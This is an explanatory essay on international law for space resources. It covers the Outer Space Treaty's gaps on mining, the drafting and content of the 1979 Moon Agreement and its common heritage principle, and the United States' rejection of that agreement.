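# International Regimes for Sharing Space Resources: The Moon Agreement, the Hague Building Blocks and the UN Working Group

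## Space resources and the rules of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty

Space resources are the non-living materials that people could extract beyond Earth, such as water ice on the Moon or metals in asteroids. The law on who may take them starts from the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, formally the *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*, which binds all the major space powers. The treaty predates the first crewed Moon landing and has no article on mining. States have argued since the 1970s over what rules should fill that gap.

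Suppose a company wants to mine ice in a crater near the Moon's south pole and sell it to a nearby base, whose crew would drink some of the water and split the rest into hydrogen and oxygen for rocket fuel. The Outer Space Treaty is reasonably clear about whose permission the company needs. It is less clear about whether the company owns what it digs up, whether it can keep a rival out of the crater, and whether it owes anything to countries that have no space programme.

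### The resources, and how near anyone is to extracting them

Water is the main target of most current missions. The Sun stays so low at the lunar poles that its light never reaches the floors of some craters, where ice can survive for billions of years. In 2009 NASA crashed a spent rocket stage into one of these craters, Cabeus, and found water in the plume. Nobody yet knows how much ice there is in total or how hard it would be to dig. Good sites are also scarce. The rim of Shackleton crater, beside the south pole, has ample sunlight for solar panels within reach of permanently dark ground, as The Planetary Society's *Chang’e-7* explains, and both China and the United States are interested in the area for a base.

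The other candidates are further from use. Regolith, the loose dust and rubble that covers the Moon, could shield a base from radiation, and oxygen makes up more than two-fifths of its mass, though it is locked in minerals. Some asteroids contain iron, nickel and platinum-group metals. Helium-3 is a rare form of helium that the solar wind has implanted in lunar soil; it is useful for cooling quantum computers and might one day fuel a type of fusion reactor that nobody has built. It occurs at a few parts per billion, so a single kilogram would mean processing something over a hundred thousand tonnes of soil. (Whether sunlight and orbits also count as space resources is disputed.)

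Nobody has yet extracted space resources to sell or to supply a mission. The closest anyone has come was on Mars, where an instrument on NASA's Perseverance rover made 122 grams of oxygen from the atmosphere between 2021 and 2023. A NASA drill reached the Moon's south polar region in March 2025, but the lander came to rest on its side and the drill never entered the ground.

Prospecting comes next, but it was delayed in 2026. China had planned to launch Chang'e-7 on 24 August, with an orbiter, a lander, a rover and a "hopper" that would leap into dark craters to test for ice. The rocket was already at the launch site when the China Manned Space Agency called off the attempt. The agency gave no technical details. A typhoon was probably a factor, according to Scientific American's *China delays ambitious Chang’e 7 moon mission until 2027* (2026), while Tomaswick (2026), in *China Postpones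 the Chang’e-7 Mission*, suspected an engineering problem. The launch will now come in 2027 at the earliest. The delay also affects planning for a lunar base because, as Tomaswick points out, engineers need to know how accessible polar ice is, and how easy it is to process, before they can decide what a base there requires.

The American counterpart is VIPER, a water-prospecting rover that NASA cancelled and then revived. NASA has agreed to pay Blue Origin up to $190 million to land it on the Moon in late 2027. By October 2026 engineers in Houston had assembled the rover and were running final tests, according to Xinhua's wire story *美航空航天局公布月球车最新研发进展及任务规划* (2026). Its transport looks less secure, because VIPER is to travel on Blue Origin's second Blue Moon lander, and NASA sought a different launcher for the first after the company's New Glenn rocket exploded, as Spaceflight Now's *NASA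 head urges new launcher for Blue Origin’s moon landers* (2026) reported in June.

Plans for bases are much further along than this prospecting. In November, *NASA unveils $10 billion in moon base contracts* (Dinner, 2026) reported contracts worth up to $10 billion to carry cargo for a base that NASA wants ready for astronauts by 2032. China aims to land people by 2030 and to start building a research station with Russia in 2031. In an August update, NASA (2026) said it planned more than twenty robotic landings through 2029. As of mid-November, the next lander due to launch was Griffin-1, in late 2026, with four more commercial landers to follow in 2027, according to Jspace News' *Griffin-1 and the Moon landers lined up to launch next* (2026). These missions will mostly deliver instruments and test vehicles. The first three Moon Base missions that NASA (2026) described in May carry cameras,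 a laser reflector, a small rover and equipment to study bright patches on the surface, and none is meant to extract anything.

Asteroid mining is even further off. Space agencies have brought back only scientific samples, the largest being the roughly 120 grams that NASA's OSIRIS-REx probe returned from the asteroid Bennu in 2023. AstroForge, a startup that hopes to mine platinum-group metals, lost contact with its scouting probe soon after launch in February 2025. Estimates of the potential profits are nevertheless enormous. The international lawyer Radi, in *Space Mining in Practice*, cites a database estimate of $1.5 trillion in profit from the ten most cost-effective asteroids. That estimate depends on machinery that does not exist and on prices that would presumably fall once the metal arrived.

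The company in the example is some years from extracting its first tonne of ice, but it has reason to care about the law now because investors want to know what they will own before they pay for the technology.

### What the treaty allows the company to do

A company needs a government's permission to operate in space. It does not need a licence from the United Nations, and no international office exists that could issue one. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty requires "authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party" for a company's activities. It also makes states internationally responsible for what their companies do in space, just as they are for their own agencies, so a state answers to other states if its company breaks the treaty's rules. Under Article VII, states that launch an object, or have it launched, are also liable for damage it does to others. The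 treaty does not define which state is the "appropriate" one when a company has its headquarters in one country and launches from another, or specify what supervision must consist of.

The licence cannot give the company ownership of the crater, because the non-appropriation rule in Article II bars states from making any part of space their own, including the Moon and asteroids, whether by a claim of sovereignty, by "use or occupation", or by any other means. On Earth, a state that held and administered unclaimed land for long enough could come to own it. The words "use or occupation" rule this out in space, so twenty years of digging in the crater would give the company's state no claim to the ground. Whether digging out the ice and selling it counts as appropriation is the most contested question in this field, and a later section covers it.

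Under Article VIII, the state that has registered a space object, such as an excavator, keeps jurisdiction and control over it and any people aboard, and its owner still owns it wherever it lands. National law therefore continues to apply to the excavator, even though no country owns the soil beneath it. The article also covers objects "landed or constructed on a celestial body", which seems to include a processing plant that robots assemble on the Moon from imported parts. A plant made mostly of lunar soil would be a harder case, because the quoted sentence concerns objects launched into space.

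Both the company and its rival can appeal to Article I. Its second paragraph makes space free for all states to use without discrimination and guarantees "free access to all areas of celestial bodies". The company relies on that freedom to dig, and a competitor can rely on it to drive into the same crater. The first paragraph requires exploration and use to be "for the benefit and in the interests of all countries", whatever their level of development. This is the closest the treaty comes to a rule on benefit-sharing, which means passing on part of the gains to states that did not do the extracting. No article fixes a share or defines what counts as a benefit (money, data, a seat on a mission), and the treaty sets up no body to collect or distribute benefits.

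Article IX of the treaty addresses the risk that operators will disrupt each other's work. It requires states to act with "due regard to the corresponding interests" of the other parties. If a state has reason to believe that an activity planned by it or its nationals would cause "potentially harmful interference" with the peaceful activities of others, it must hold "appropriate international consultations" before going ahead. A state that fears interference from someone else's plans may also request consultations, but the planning state initially judges whether its own project is likely to interfere. The article sets no deadline and does not define harmful interference. It also does not require the parties to reach agreement, and the treaty provides no court or arbitrator if the talks fail.

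Radi tests these rules on a case much like the following. Company A announces a mission to a particular area of the Moon. Company B, from another country, gets there first and starts work, and A's team arrives a few months later. The case raises the questions of whether either company has a prior right to the resources and, if neither does, how they can work side by side when each one's machinery throws up dust that can damage the other's. Under the treaty, A gains no right by announcing first. B's earlier landing gives it a claim to due regard, and probably to consultation before A sets up nearby, but no right to close the area. Article XII supports this by requiring installations on the Moon to be open to representatives of other parties, on a reciprocal basis and after reasonable notice. Radi concludes that the existing principles help with some of these questions but don't resolve others,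 which seems right. The treaty is strongest on who is responsible for a company and has very little on how two companies should divide a crater.

### Whom the rules bind

A state can sign and ratify the Outer Space Treaty or accede to it later, and under Article XIV it is bound from the day it deposits the document. The Secure World Foundation (2025), a space policy think tank, counted 116 parties. Many lawyers hold that the treaty's core rules, including non-appropriation, have also become customary law, which binds even states that have not joined the treaty. Its more detailed procedures are less likely to have that status. Under Article XV, an amendment binds only the states that accept it, so new rules on mining could not be imposed on a state that rejected them.

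Any party can also withdraw its consent to the treaty under Article XVI by giving written notice to the depositary governments (Britain, Russia as successor to the Soviet Union, and the United States). The withdrawal takes effect one year later. The state need not give a reason, and the treaty imposes no penalty. Developing a lunar mine would take much longer than a year, but a state that left would also lose the treaty's protection for its own equipment and operations.

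With non-binding principles, by contrast, states agree only to recommend certain conduct, often through a resolution of the UN General Assembly. A state that ignores the recommendation breaks no law, though it may face political consequences. Such principles can still gain legal force. A government can copy them into the conditions of its licences, which makes them binding on the companies it supervises. They can also develop into a treaty, as happened with the Outer Space Treaty. The General Assembly unanimously adopted a declaration of legal principles for space in December 1963, and the treaty, which recalls that declaration in its preamble, followed just over three years later.

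States negotiate both kinds of text in the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS), which dates from 1959 and reports to the General Assembly. A proposal usually starts in one of its two subcommittees, the Scientific and Technical Subcommittee or the Legal Subcommittee, then goes to the full committee and on to the Assembly. Hasan Abbas, a Pakistani delegate who used to coordinate the developing countries' group on space matters, described the committee's history in an interview, Open Lunar Foundation's *Inside COPUOS*. In its first two decades, the committee produced the five UN space treaties. It then produced resolutions for about twenty years, and since the early 2000s it has produced mostly guidelines, such as those on space debris. Abbas said that no binding treaty is under discussion now, but he would not rule one out for the future.

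COPUOS decides by consensus rather than by vote, so any member can stop a text by objecting to it. Abbas, who has worked inside the system for years and defends it, regards this as an asset because slow agreement lasts, and lasting agreement matters most where states cannot easily check on one another. That is plausible, but the rule also gives the most reluctant member the most influence over the drafting, and one easy way to keep that member from objecting is to make the wording vaguer. In the Secure World Foundation's count, 18 members of the committee were not parties to the Outer Space Treaty, and 30 parties to the treaty were not members of the committee. Some states can therefore block a text on how to apply a treaty that does not bind them, while others that are bound by it have no part in the consensus. The committee also faces practical strains in 2026, which are discussed with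 its working group on space resources.

Three positions have formed on what to add to the 1967 rules. Supporters of joint management want states to treat space resources as the common heritage of mankind, run their extraction through an international regime and share the gains, as the Moon Agreement of 1979 envisages. Supporters of national licensing hold that each state may authorise its own companies under its own mining law, within the limits of the Outer Space Treaty, as the United States has done since 2015. Supporters of a middle position want a negotiated framework in which governments would still issue licences but follow common rules on matters such as registration, safety and benefit-sharing. An expert group in The Hague published the elements of such a framework in 2019, and the UN working group is trying to finish a set of principles in 2027.

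## The Moon Agreement and the case for common heritage

Supporters of joint management already have a treaty, the UN General Assembly's *Agreement Governing the Activities of States on the Moon* (1979), which commits its parties to set up an international regime once extraction is close. The International Institute of Space Law (2024) describes it as the only space treaty developed for activities on celestial bodies, and says states have largely disregarded it. Only 17 states are parties, not including the United States, Russia or China. The treaty is still the fullest version of the joint-management position that governments have agreed on for space, and people on both sides of the argument often misdescribe it.

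### How states drafted it, 1970–1979

Two diplomats brought common heritage into UN debates in 1967. Aldo Armando Cocca, Argentina's delegate to the Legal Subcommittee, argued that mankind had become a subject of international law and that outer space was its common property. Later that year Malta's ambassador, Arvid Pardo, proposed that the General Assembly declare the deep seabed the common heritage of mankind. The seabed talks ran alongside the Moon talks throughout the 1970s, and Tuerk (2009), in *The Negotiation of the "Moon Agreement"*, doubts that the principle would have entered a space treaty without the seabed talks. His account is first-hand but hardly neutral, because he was Austria's delegate and wrote the text that broke the deadlock.

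In June 1970, Cocca submitted the first draft agreement, which dealt only with natural resources. It called them the common heritage of all mankind, required that their benefits go to all peoples without discrimination, and proposed separate rules for materials used where they were found and materials brought to Earth. Marboe (2019) notes in *Study of the drafting history of the Moon Agreement* that the United States was among those that supported the draft.

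The Soviet Union proposed a different treaty in June 1971, when its foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, sent a draft to the General Assembly and asked it to take up the subject. His letter, quoted in *Lunar pact sought* (Press, 1971), called for using the Moon "exclusively in the interests of peace". The draft was mostly about keeping weapons and military activity off the Moon. It barred anyone, including states, from owning the surface or the subsoil, but it did not cover other celestial bodies, common heritage or commercial exploitation. That November the Assembly asked COPUOS to work on a treaty and to include special rules on resources.

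Disagreement over the word "heritage" then held up the talks for most of the decade. According to Fukushima and Akiyama's *Why the Moon Agreement was Adopted Despite Major States' Opposition* (2026), the Soviet delegation objected in a 1973 paper that the term did not exist in Soviet civil law and could have only a philosophical meaning. The Soviet Union also disliked the idea of an international organisation managing, or even owning, space resources. Many developing countries, however, asked for the same regime as for the seabed, with an authority acting on behalf of mankind. India argued in 1973 that nobody should exploit lunar resources except under the future regime.

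The United States accepted the common heritage principle but refused any moratorium on extraction before a regime existed. Under its 1972 proposal, the parties would meet to negotiate benefit-sharing as soon as a third of them reported that practical use of the resources had begun or was likely to begin within two years. Until then, use "should continue to be unimpeded".

Tuerk's 1978 compromise kept the disputed phrase but limited its meaning. Common heritage "finds its expression in" the agreement's own provisions, so nobody could use the phrase to import seabed rules into space. States would not set up the regime until there was a practical need for it. The developing countries got the principle and stopped insisting on a moratorium. Marboe and others credit Brazil with the limiting words, but these already appear in the Austrian paper annexed to the United Nations' *Report of the Committee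 on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space* (1978), so Brazil probably suggested them during the informal talks that produced that paper. The negotiators later strengthened the common heritage sentence. In the 1978 version, the Moon and its resources "shall be considered" common heritage "for the purposes of this Agreement", while in the final version they "are" common heritage.

A working group of the whole committee reached consensus in July 1979, but the delegations did not all understand what they had agreed in the same way. The United Nations yearbook for 1979 records that Belgium, in that spring's session, had called common heritage a moral and political concept with no precise legal significance. The Assembly nevertheless adopted the agreement without a vote on 5 December 1979. The resolution's sponsors included the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States.

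Fukushima and Akiyama ask how this could happen when the major space powers opposed so much of the content. They point to the growth of COPUOS from 24 members to about 50, many of them newly independent, and to the consensus procedure, which pushed every delegation towards the least it could accept. The growth in membership seems unlikely to have been decisive, since either superpower could have blocked the text by objecting and both sponsored it instead. Postponing the regime probably mattered more, because it allowed governments to agree on a principle without agreeing on what it would require of them.

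The agreement needed only five ratifications, from any states, to enter into force, whereas the Outer Space Treaty could not enter into force without Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States. Tuerk attributes the low threshold to the drafters' belief that they were writing rules valid for all states, whether or not they joined. The United Nations treaty record lists the first five as the Philippines, Uruguay, Chile, the Netherlands and Austria, whose ratification brought the agreement into force on 11 July 1984.

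### Common heritage, "province of all mankind" and an open commons

International lawyers distinguish several ways in which a place can belong to no state. *Terra nullius* is land that a state can claim by occupying it first. The non-appropriation rule already excludes this status in space. In an open commons (*res communis*), nobody can own the area but everybody may use it and take from it, as with fishing on the high seas. Common heritage also rules out ownership but adds joint management and a duty to share the benefits.

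Marques de Azevedo (2024), in *Regulating Space Resource Activities in a Fair and Equitable Manner*, treats equitable sharing as the fundamental difference between an open commons and common heritage. In an open commons, the ice-mining company from the previous section would need a licence from its own government and would have to avoid interfering with others, but it could keep everything it earned. Under common heritage, it would mine under rules that states had agreed on, and some of the gain would go to countries that had never sent anything to the Moon.

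The Moon Agreement uses both "province of all mankind" and "common heritage", similar phrases that people often confuse but that apply to different things. Article 4, repeating the Outer Space Treaty on this point, calls "the exploration and use of the moon" the province of all mankind, while Article 11 calls "the moon and its natural resources" the common heritage of mankind. The older phrase, "province of all mankind", describes an activity and most naturally means that every country is entitled to take part in it. Marques de Azevedo, following the space lawyer Frans von der Dunk, reads it as describing an open commons. The Soviet delegation evidently saw a difference too, since it spent years trying to keep the older phrase and avoid the newer one.

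Article 4 goes further than the 1967 treaty in one respect, by requiring "due regard" for the interests of "present and future generations" and for the need to promote higher standards of living, but it gives no procedure for meeting this requirement.

Scholars disagree about which elements make up common heritage. Marques de Azevedo surveys several versions. Kemal Baslar counts only two core elements, international management and a ban on appropriation. G.J.H. van Hoof adds peaceful use and equitable benefit-sharing. Christopher Joyner describes a much more demanding variant, which grew out of the developing countries' campaign in the 1970s for a new international economic order. In that variant, the international community owns the area and its resources outright, and a special institution acts as trustee and gives developing countries preference when it distributes the revenue.

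The Moon Agreement does not adopt Joyner's variant. Article 11 bars international organisations, as well as states and companies, from owning the Moon, so neither the United Nations nor a future mining authority could own it.

### What the agreement covers and permits

Article 1 extends the rules from the Moon to every other celestial body in the solar system except Earth, unless "specific legal norms enter into force" for one of them. States could therefore write a separate treaty for asteroids, for example, and it would take precedence there. References to the Moon include orbits around it and trajectories to it. The agreement does not cover meteorites that have fallen to Earth.

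It is less clear whether the Agreement covers sunlight. *SPS International Agreements*, the Space Studies Institute's analysis of the Austrian draft, concluded that the draft focused on tangible resources and proposed no rules for solar energy, even though it treated an orbit around the Moon as legally equivalent to the Moon.

The Agreement plainly allows some use of resources. Article 6 gives parties the right to collect samples, which "remain at the disposal of" the states that collected them, though those states should consider sharing a portion with other parties and with scientists. In the course of scientific investigations, parties may also use lunar materials "in quantities appropriate for the support of their missions". A research crew could presumably drink melted polar ice, and perhaps make fuel from it for the journey home. It is less clear whether a business could sell the ice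 to that crew, because only the crew would be doing science. Article 6 also does not define how much is "appropriate", so a large permanent base that called itself a research station could try to justify using large quantities.

The core of the agreement is Article 11, which has eight paragraphs.

Paragraph 1 declares the common heritage principle and refers the reader to the rest of the agreement, "in particular" paragraph 5, for its meaning. COPUOS recorded its understanding that the principle also applies to the other celestial bodies.

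**Paragraph 2** repeats the non-appropriation rule of the Outer Space Treaty almost word for word.

Paragraph 3 applies that rule to property. The surface, the subsurface and "natural resources in place" cannot become the property of any state, organisation, company or person, and installing equipment creates no ownership of the ground beneath it. The Soviet draft of 1971 contains a very similar clause. The most important words are "in place", which cover ice in the crater floor but not, on an ordinary reading, ice in the company's tank. Marques de Azevedo reasonably infers that whoever extracts a resource can own it, though the paragraph contains no such rule. The paragraph is also "without prejudice to the international regime", so a future regime could apparently grant rights in a deposit that nobody may claim alone.

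**Paragraph 4** preserves the right of all parties to explore and use the Moon without discrimination.

**Paragraph 5** contains the main obligation, which is to create rules later. The parties "undertake to establish an international regime, including appropriate procedures", to govern exploitation "as such exploitation is about to become feasible".

Paragraph 6 requires parties to inform the UN Secretary-General, the public and scientists of any natural resources they discover, as far as is "feasible and practicable". This is meant to help states set up the regime, presumably because it is hard to negotiate over deposits that only one side knows about.

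**Paragraph 7** sets out the regime's four main purposes:

- the "orderly and safe development" of the resources;
- their "rational management", which Jakhu, Hobe and Freeland (2010), in *The Appropriateness of the Moon Agreement for Lunar Exploration and Use*, take to mean avoiding waste;
- the "expansion of opportunities" in their use;
- an "equitable sharing" of the resulting benefits among all parties to the agreement.

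The sharing must give "special consideration" to developing countries and to countries that have contributed "either directly or indirectly" to exploring the Moon. The words "either directly or indirectly" were not in the Austrian draft. They widen the second group, perhaps to countries that supplied parts or tracking stations for someone else's mission. Only parties to the agreement take part in the sharing, so a poor country that stays out has no claim under this paragraph, even though paragraph 1 refers to all mankind.

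Paragraph 8 requires all activities involving natural resources to be compatible with those purposes and with Article 6's rules on samples and mission supplies.

Article 7 could also have blocked mining altogether, because it requires parties to prevent disruption of the "existing balance" of the lunar environment, and it is difficult to mine without causing some disruption. COPUOS therefore recorded that it intended the article to minimize damage from exploitation, not to prohibit it.

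### What it leaves open

The agreement does not define when exploitation is "about to become feasible" or specify who decides. The American proposal of 1972 had a test, the two-year forecast by a third of the parties, but the final text omits it. The closest provision is Article 18, on review. Once the agreement had been in force for ten years, the General Assembly was to put the question of a review on its provisional agenda. A third of the parties can also ask the Secretary-General to convene a review conference at any time after the first five years, if a majority of the parties agree. With 17 parties, six must ask and nine must agree. The conference must also consider how to implement Article 11, paragraph 5, taking account of "any relevant technological developments". No conference had met when Tuerk spoke in 2009.

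Jakhu and colleagues guessed in 2010 that exploitation might become feasible in 30 or 40 years and that negotiating the regime might take another 10 to 20. On those figures, if parties waited until mining was imminent to start negotiating, the first decade or two of mining would take place without a regime.

The agreement also does not settle who would run the regime. Negotiators did not adopt the developing countries' proposal for an international authority, and the word "regime" could mean anything from a mining agency that issues licences to a set of common rules that each government applies to its own companies. Marques de Azevedo suggests that either a specialised organisation or a UN committee could run it. The agreement has no rules on how such a body would vote, who would pay for it or whether a company could appeal against its decisions.

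The clause also leaves the shares undefined. Jakhu and colleagues stress that "equitable" does not mean "equal", and that the clause protects those who invest as well as those who cannot. In their view, it favours poorer countries only in that they would receive something without having contributed. But the clause does not indicate how much weight each side's claim should have. It would be compatible with a levy on profits, free access to survey data, or places for foreign scientists on missions. Marques de Azevedo cites the lawyer Bin Cheng, whose reading seems to allow technical advances from space activity to satisfy the requirement by themselves. On that view, a mining state might owe very little beyond what it would have done anyway. Marques de Azevedo would prefer some direct financial benefit, but accepts that this is a matter for negotiation.

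The most disputed gap in the agreement is what a party may do before the regime exists. The agreement does not expressly ban or permit commercial extraction in the meantime. The final text includes neither India's wording nor the American promise of "unimpeded" use.

Marques de Azevedo argues that there cannot be a moratorium, because no one can tell that exploitation is about to become feasible until someone has done some. This is not very convincing, since prospecting and small trials could show that mining was close, and "about to become" suggests a moment before it starts. The drafting history is better evidence. The United States told the Assembly's Special Political Committee in 1979 that the agreement imposed no moratorium, and Tuerk, who wrote the compromise, reports that the developing countries had given up their demand for one.

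A party that licensed the ice-mining company today would therefore probably not be in breach just because no regime exists. It would still have to comply with paragraph 8, which makes the four purposes relevant to every resource activity. It is unclear how a single company could operate in a way "compatible" with equitable sharing when nobody has agreed what that means. A cautious government might tell its licensees to publish their survey data and set aside some revenue. The party would also have to negotiate the regime in good faith, and the eventual rules might change the terms on which the company operated.

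### The argument for joint management

Defenders of common heritage argue from the position of countries that will reach the Moon late. An open commons gives every state the same legal right to mine the Moon, but van Hoof points out, in an argument Marques de Azevedo takes up, that only states with the means to get there can benefit. In 1979 most of the world's governments had no space programme, and many had only recently become independent. They had seen a few countries with better ships and weapons divide up other people's land, and they did not want a legal order that gave the same advantage to countries with the best rockets. During the drafting, India's delegation insisted that any lunar regime reflect the interests and needs of developing countries.

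Marques de Azevedo makes a similar case today. He argues that the wealth and technology some countries gained from colonialism gave them a head start that led to their present space capabilities, and that space activity should narrow the gap. Someone who rejects this history as a ground for payment could still accept a weaker version of the argument, which is that the best polar sites are few, nobody made the ice, and arriving first is a poor reason to keep all the proceeds. The weaker version does not establish how large the latecomers' share should be, particularly when the miners bear all the cost and risk.

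Preventing conflict was also a motive from the beginning. The agreement's preamble expresses the desire to prevent the Moon "from becoming an area of international conflict". Peter Jankowitsch, the Austrian chairman of COPUOS, opened its 1978 session by describing a possible industrial system with a lunar mine, a launcher for the ore and a factory in space. He then urged members to strengthen international treaties so that space would not become "a mere battlefield". Jakhu and colleagues made the comparison with colonial conquest in 2010, when the likely participants already included China, India and private companies.

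Some of the agreement's provisions would help in a case like the one in the previous section, where two companies want the same area. If the companies' states were parties, each state would have to tell the other promptly about its plans once it learned of the overlap (Article 5). A station could occupy only the area it needed (Article 9). A state that received a request for consultations over a suspected breach or interference would have to begin them "without delay", and any other party could join in. If the talks failed, either side could seek the Secretary-General's help without the other's consent (Article 15). These duties are more specific than those in the Outer Space Treaty, but the agreement still does not provide for a binding ruling.

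None of these procedures depends on common heritage, and states could adopt them without sharing any benefits. The argument for common heritage has to be about incentives. A state that expects some return from whatever others extract has less reason to rush for the best crater or to obstruct those who reach it first. That seems plausible if the return is large enough to influence the state's decisions, which the agreement doesn't guarantee.

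Another argument concerns who has the authority to make the rules. A state has jurisdiction over its nationals but no territory in space. A working paper put before the United Nations Legal Subcommittee in 2019 concluded that national law can regulate what a company does but cannot settle the legal status of space itself, so international law must govern the exploitation of resources. Jakhu and colleagues add that investors should want this too, because a mine needs rights that other governments recognise. This supports having a common framework, but it doesn't by itself favour common heritage over the negotiated licensing rules that supporters of a middle position want.

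Defenders also argue that states should agree before extraction starts, while no government knows for certain whether it will benefit and no company has invested in a site under the old rules. A group of parties to the agreement made this case in a 2008 joint statement, which Tuerk summarises. They called it an "intelligent approach" to fix the principle first and leave the detailed regime until states know the technical and political facts, and they stressed that the agreement does not prohibit commercial use or exclude private companies. The Multinational Monitor (1980) reported that the US State Department had defended the agreement on similar grounds that year. Supporters in that debate emphasised that the treaty set no firm rules for developing the Moon and that its version of common heritage came from its own text, not from the law of the sea.

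The Moon Agreement follows only part of this advice. It fixed the four purposes early, which narrows what the parties can later argue about, but it postponed deciding how to divide the gains until exploitation is about to become feasible. By then governments will have a much better idea of who stands to benefit, and the companies closest to mining will be lobbying them. Jakhu and colleagues, who defend the agreement, concede that a future conference might weaken common heritage or reject it altogether.

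## Why the spacefaring states rejected the Moon Agreement

The Moon Agreement has 17 parties, far fewer than any other UN space treaty. At the start of 2025, the treaties on rescuing astronauts and on liability for damage had 100 parties each, and the treaty on registering space objects had 76, according to the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space's *Status of International Agreements relating to activities in outer space* (2025). None of the five countries that have soft-landed on the Moon (the United States, Russia, China, India and Japan) is a party to the Moon Agreement.

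### Who joined and who left

The UN's treaty record lists 11 signatories to the Moon Agreement. Seven later ratified it: Chile, the Philippines, Uruguay, the Netherlands, Austria, Morocco and Peru. France, Guatemala, India and Romania never did, so its terms do not bind them. Ten more states joined without signing first: Pakistan and Australia in 1986, Mexico in 1991, and then Kazakhstan, Belgium, Lebanon, Türkiye, Kuwait, Venezuela and, in 2018, Armenia.

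The Dutch government's treaty database also lists Colombia as a party to the Moon Agreement from March 2024, but this is probably a clerical error. The entry shows the treaty taking effect for Colombia on the day it ratified. That is the rule under the Outer Space Treaty, but the Moon Agreement takes effect for a new party only after thirty days.

Several parties to the Agreement have some space capability. Middle East Space Monitor's *Saudi Arabia's Moon Ambitions* counts Australia, Kazakhstan, Mexico, the Netherlands and Türkiye as small or medium-sized space powers, and Kazakhstan has the Baikonur launch site, which Russia leases. None of them could mount a lunar mining mission alone. Mayer (2022), in *The Moon Agreement Forty Years Later*, notes that no state that launches its own astronauts, or plans to, has ratified. India has come closest, signing in 1982, but it has not ratified.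 It landed a probe near the lunar south pole in 2023 and is preparing to launch its own crews.

Saudi Arabia joined the Moon Agreement in 2012 and gave notice in January 2023 that it would leave a year later. No state had withdrawn from a UN space treaty before, according to McGill University's *The Moon Agreement*. The UN's record of the notice cites the withdrawal clause and gives no reason, so the published explanations are inferences. Less than six months earlier, Saudi Arabia had signed the Artemis Accords, the American-led principles for lunar exploration. Listner's *Four key points regarding Saudi Arabia’s withdrawal from the Moon Agreement* connects the decision to the Accords and to the kingdom's plans for a space industry. Finnigan (2023) suggests that the kingdom may want to mine the Moon one day and to side with countries that have passed mining laws. Both explanations are plausible,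 but signing the Accords did not require Saudi Arabia to leave, since Australia and Mexico have signed them and remain parties to the Moon Agreement.

### The American decision

The United States had a larger part in writing Article 11 than its later hostility suggests. Roberts Owen, the State Department's legal adviser, gave the history in *The Moon Treaty* (1980), the record of two days of hearings before the U.S. Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. American officials saw no urgent need for a Moon treaty between 1972 and 1979. But some governments read the non-appropriation rule as a ban on mining, and the Soviet draft gave the United States a chance to put the opposite view into a treaty. The American delegation wanted to establish that states could extract resources for science, for supplying missions and for sale. It accepted the phrase "common heritage" as part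 of this effort, on the understanding that the phrase contained no rules of its own.

The opposition started outside the government. Time's *Moon treaty stirs a storm* reported that the L5 Society, a group of about 4,000 space enthusiasts, hoped to mine the Moon for materials to build a colony at L5, a gravitationally stable point in the Moon's orbit. In 1979 the society became the first citizens' space group to hire a professional lobbyist, according to Michaud, a historian of the movement. The lobbyist, Leigh Ratiner, had been the principal American negotiator on deep-seabed resources for four years. He had also represented the Kennecott Copper Corporation, according to the Multinational Monitor, and a Kennecott executive testified for the mining industry at the Senate hearings.

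In September 1979, Ratiner warned a House subcommittee against signing the treaty (*Moon Treaty Attacked in Testimony to House*, 1979). In October, Frank Church and Jacob Javits, the two senior members of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, wrote to Secretary of State Cyrus Vance that the draft could damage American economic and security interests, and asked him not to support opening it for signature. The United States supported opening it anyway. *Space Piracy*, in the libertarian magazine Reason, called for pressure on industry associations, conservative groups and science fiction organisations to help defeat the treaty. By March 1980 no member of Congress had come out in favour of it, according to *Moon Treaty Update* (1980) in L5 News, though this was the L5 Society's own newsletter.

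When the Senate hearings opened in July 1980, the administration had not yet taken a position on the treaty. Owen explained its legal effect and set out the arguments on both sides, but said an interagency task force was still studying it and would not reach a decision before 1981. NASA's administrator, Robert Frosch, described his attitude as "massive indifference", according to L5 News' *Moon Treaty Hearings* (1980). He thought lunar mining was technically feasible but far too expensive, and would have preferred to write the rules once there was something to regulate.

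According to a 1982 article republished by the National Space Society, the L5 Society's successor, the task force never reported. The incoming Reagan administration signalled its opposition to the treaty, and no president has sent it to the Senate. The L5 Society claimed all the credit for the delay, and Owen's testimony partly supports this claim, since he said the review was a response to recent criticism. The society probably mattered less after the election. The Reagan administration rejected the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea in 1982 because of its rules on seabed mining, and it would hardly have signed a space treaty based on the same principle.

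President Trump made the rejection explicit in an April 2020 executive order on space resources. The order states that the United States does not view outer space as a "global commons" or consider the Moon Agreement an effective or necessary guide for commercial activity there. It also instructs the Secretary of State to object if any state or international organisation treats the agreement as customary law. This instruction has a legal purpose, because a new customary rule generally does not bind a state that has persistently objected to it from the start. But the agreement had only 18 parties at the time and was far from becoming customary law, so the order probably mattered more as a message to investors and other governments.

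The United States has since come to oppose new binding space agreements more generally. In April 2026 a speaker at the Legal Subcommittee, evidently the American delegate, said that "we do not need further legally binding agreements" on the fundamental issues in space, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Outer Space*.

### The objections to Article 11

The critics' most legalistic claim was that Article 11 contained a hidden moratorium on mining. In *Free Enterprise and the Proposed Moon Treaty*, the Houston lawyer Dula based this claim on two paragraphs of the article. The timing in paragraph 5 suggests that the regime must be in place before mining begins, and paragraph 8 ties all resource activities to Article 6 and so, in his reading, to scientific work. Dula also noted that when NASA's general counsel, Neil Hosenball, told COPUOS that the text imposed no moratorium, he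 went on to describe only "experimental beginnings" and "pilot operations", not full-scale mines.

Owen replied by citing the negotiating record, which lawyers may use where a treaty's wording is ambiguous. Proposals for a moratorium had failed. The American delegation had also explained in 1973 that the words "in place" in paragraph 3 would let miners own what they extracted, before and after a regime existed, and nobody contradicted this. Owen added that the drafters wrote paragraph 8 to govern mining before the regime existed, which they would have had no reason to do if the treaty banned such mining.

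Owen had the stronger legal argument, though he perhaps read too much into the other delegations' silence. Representative John Breaux, who had advised the American delegation on the law of the sea, recalled that the United States had relied on similar statements about the seabed in the 1960s. It later found that they gave it no protection.

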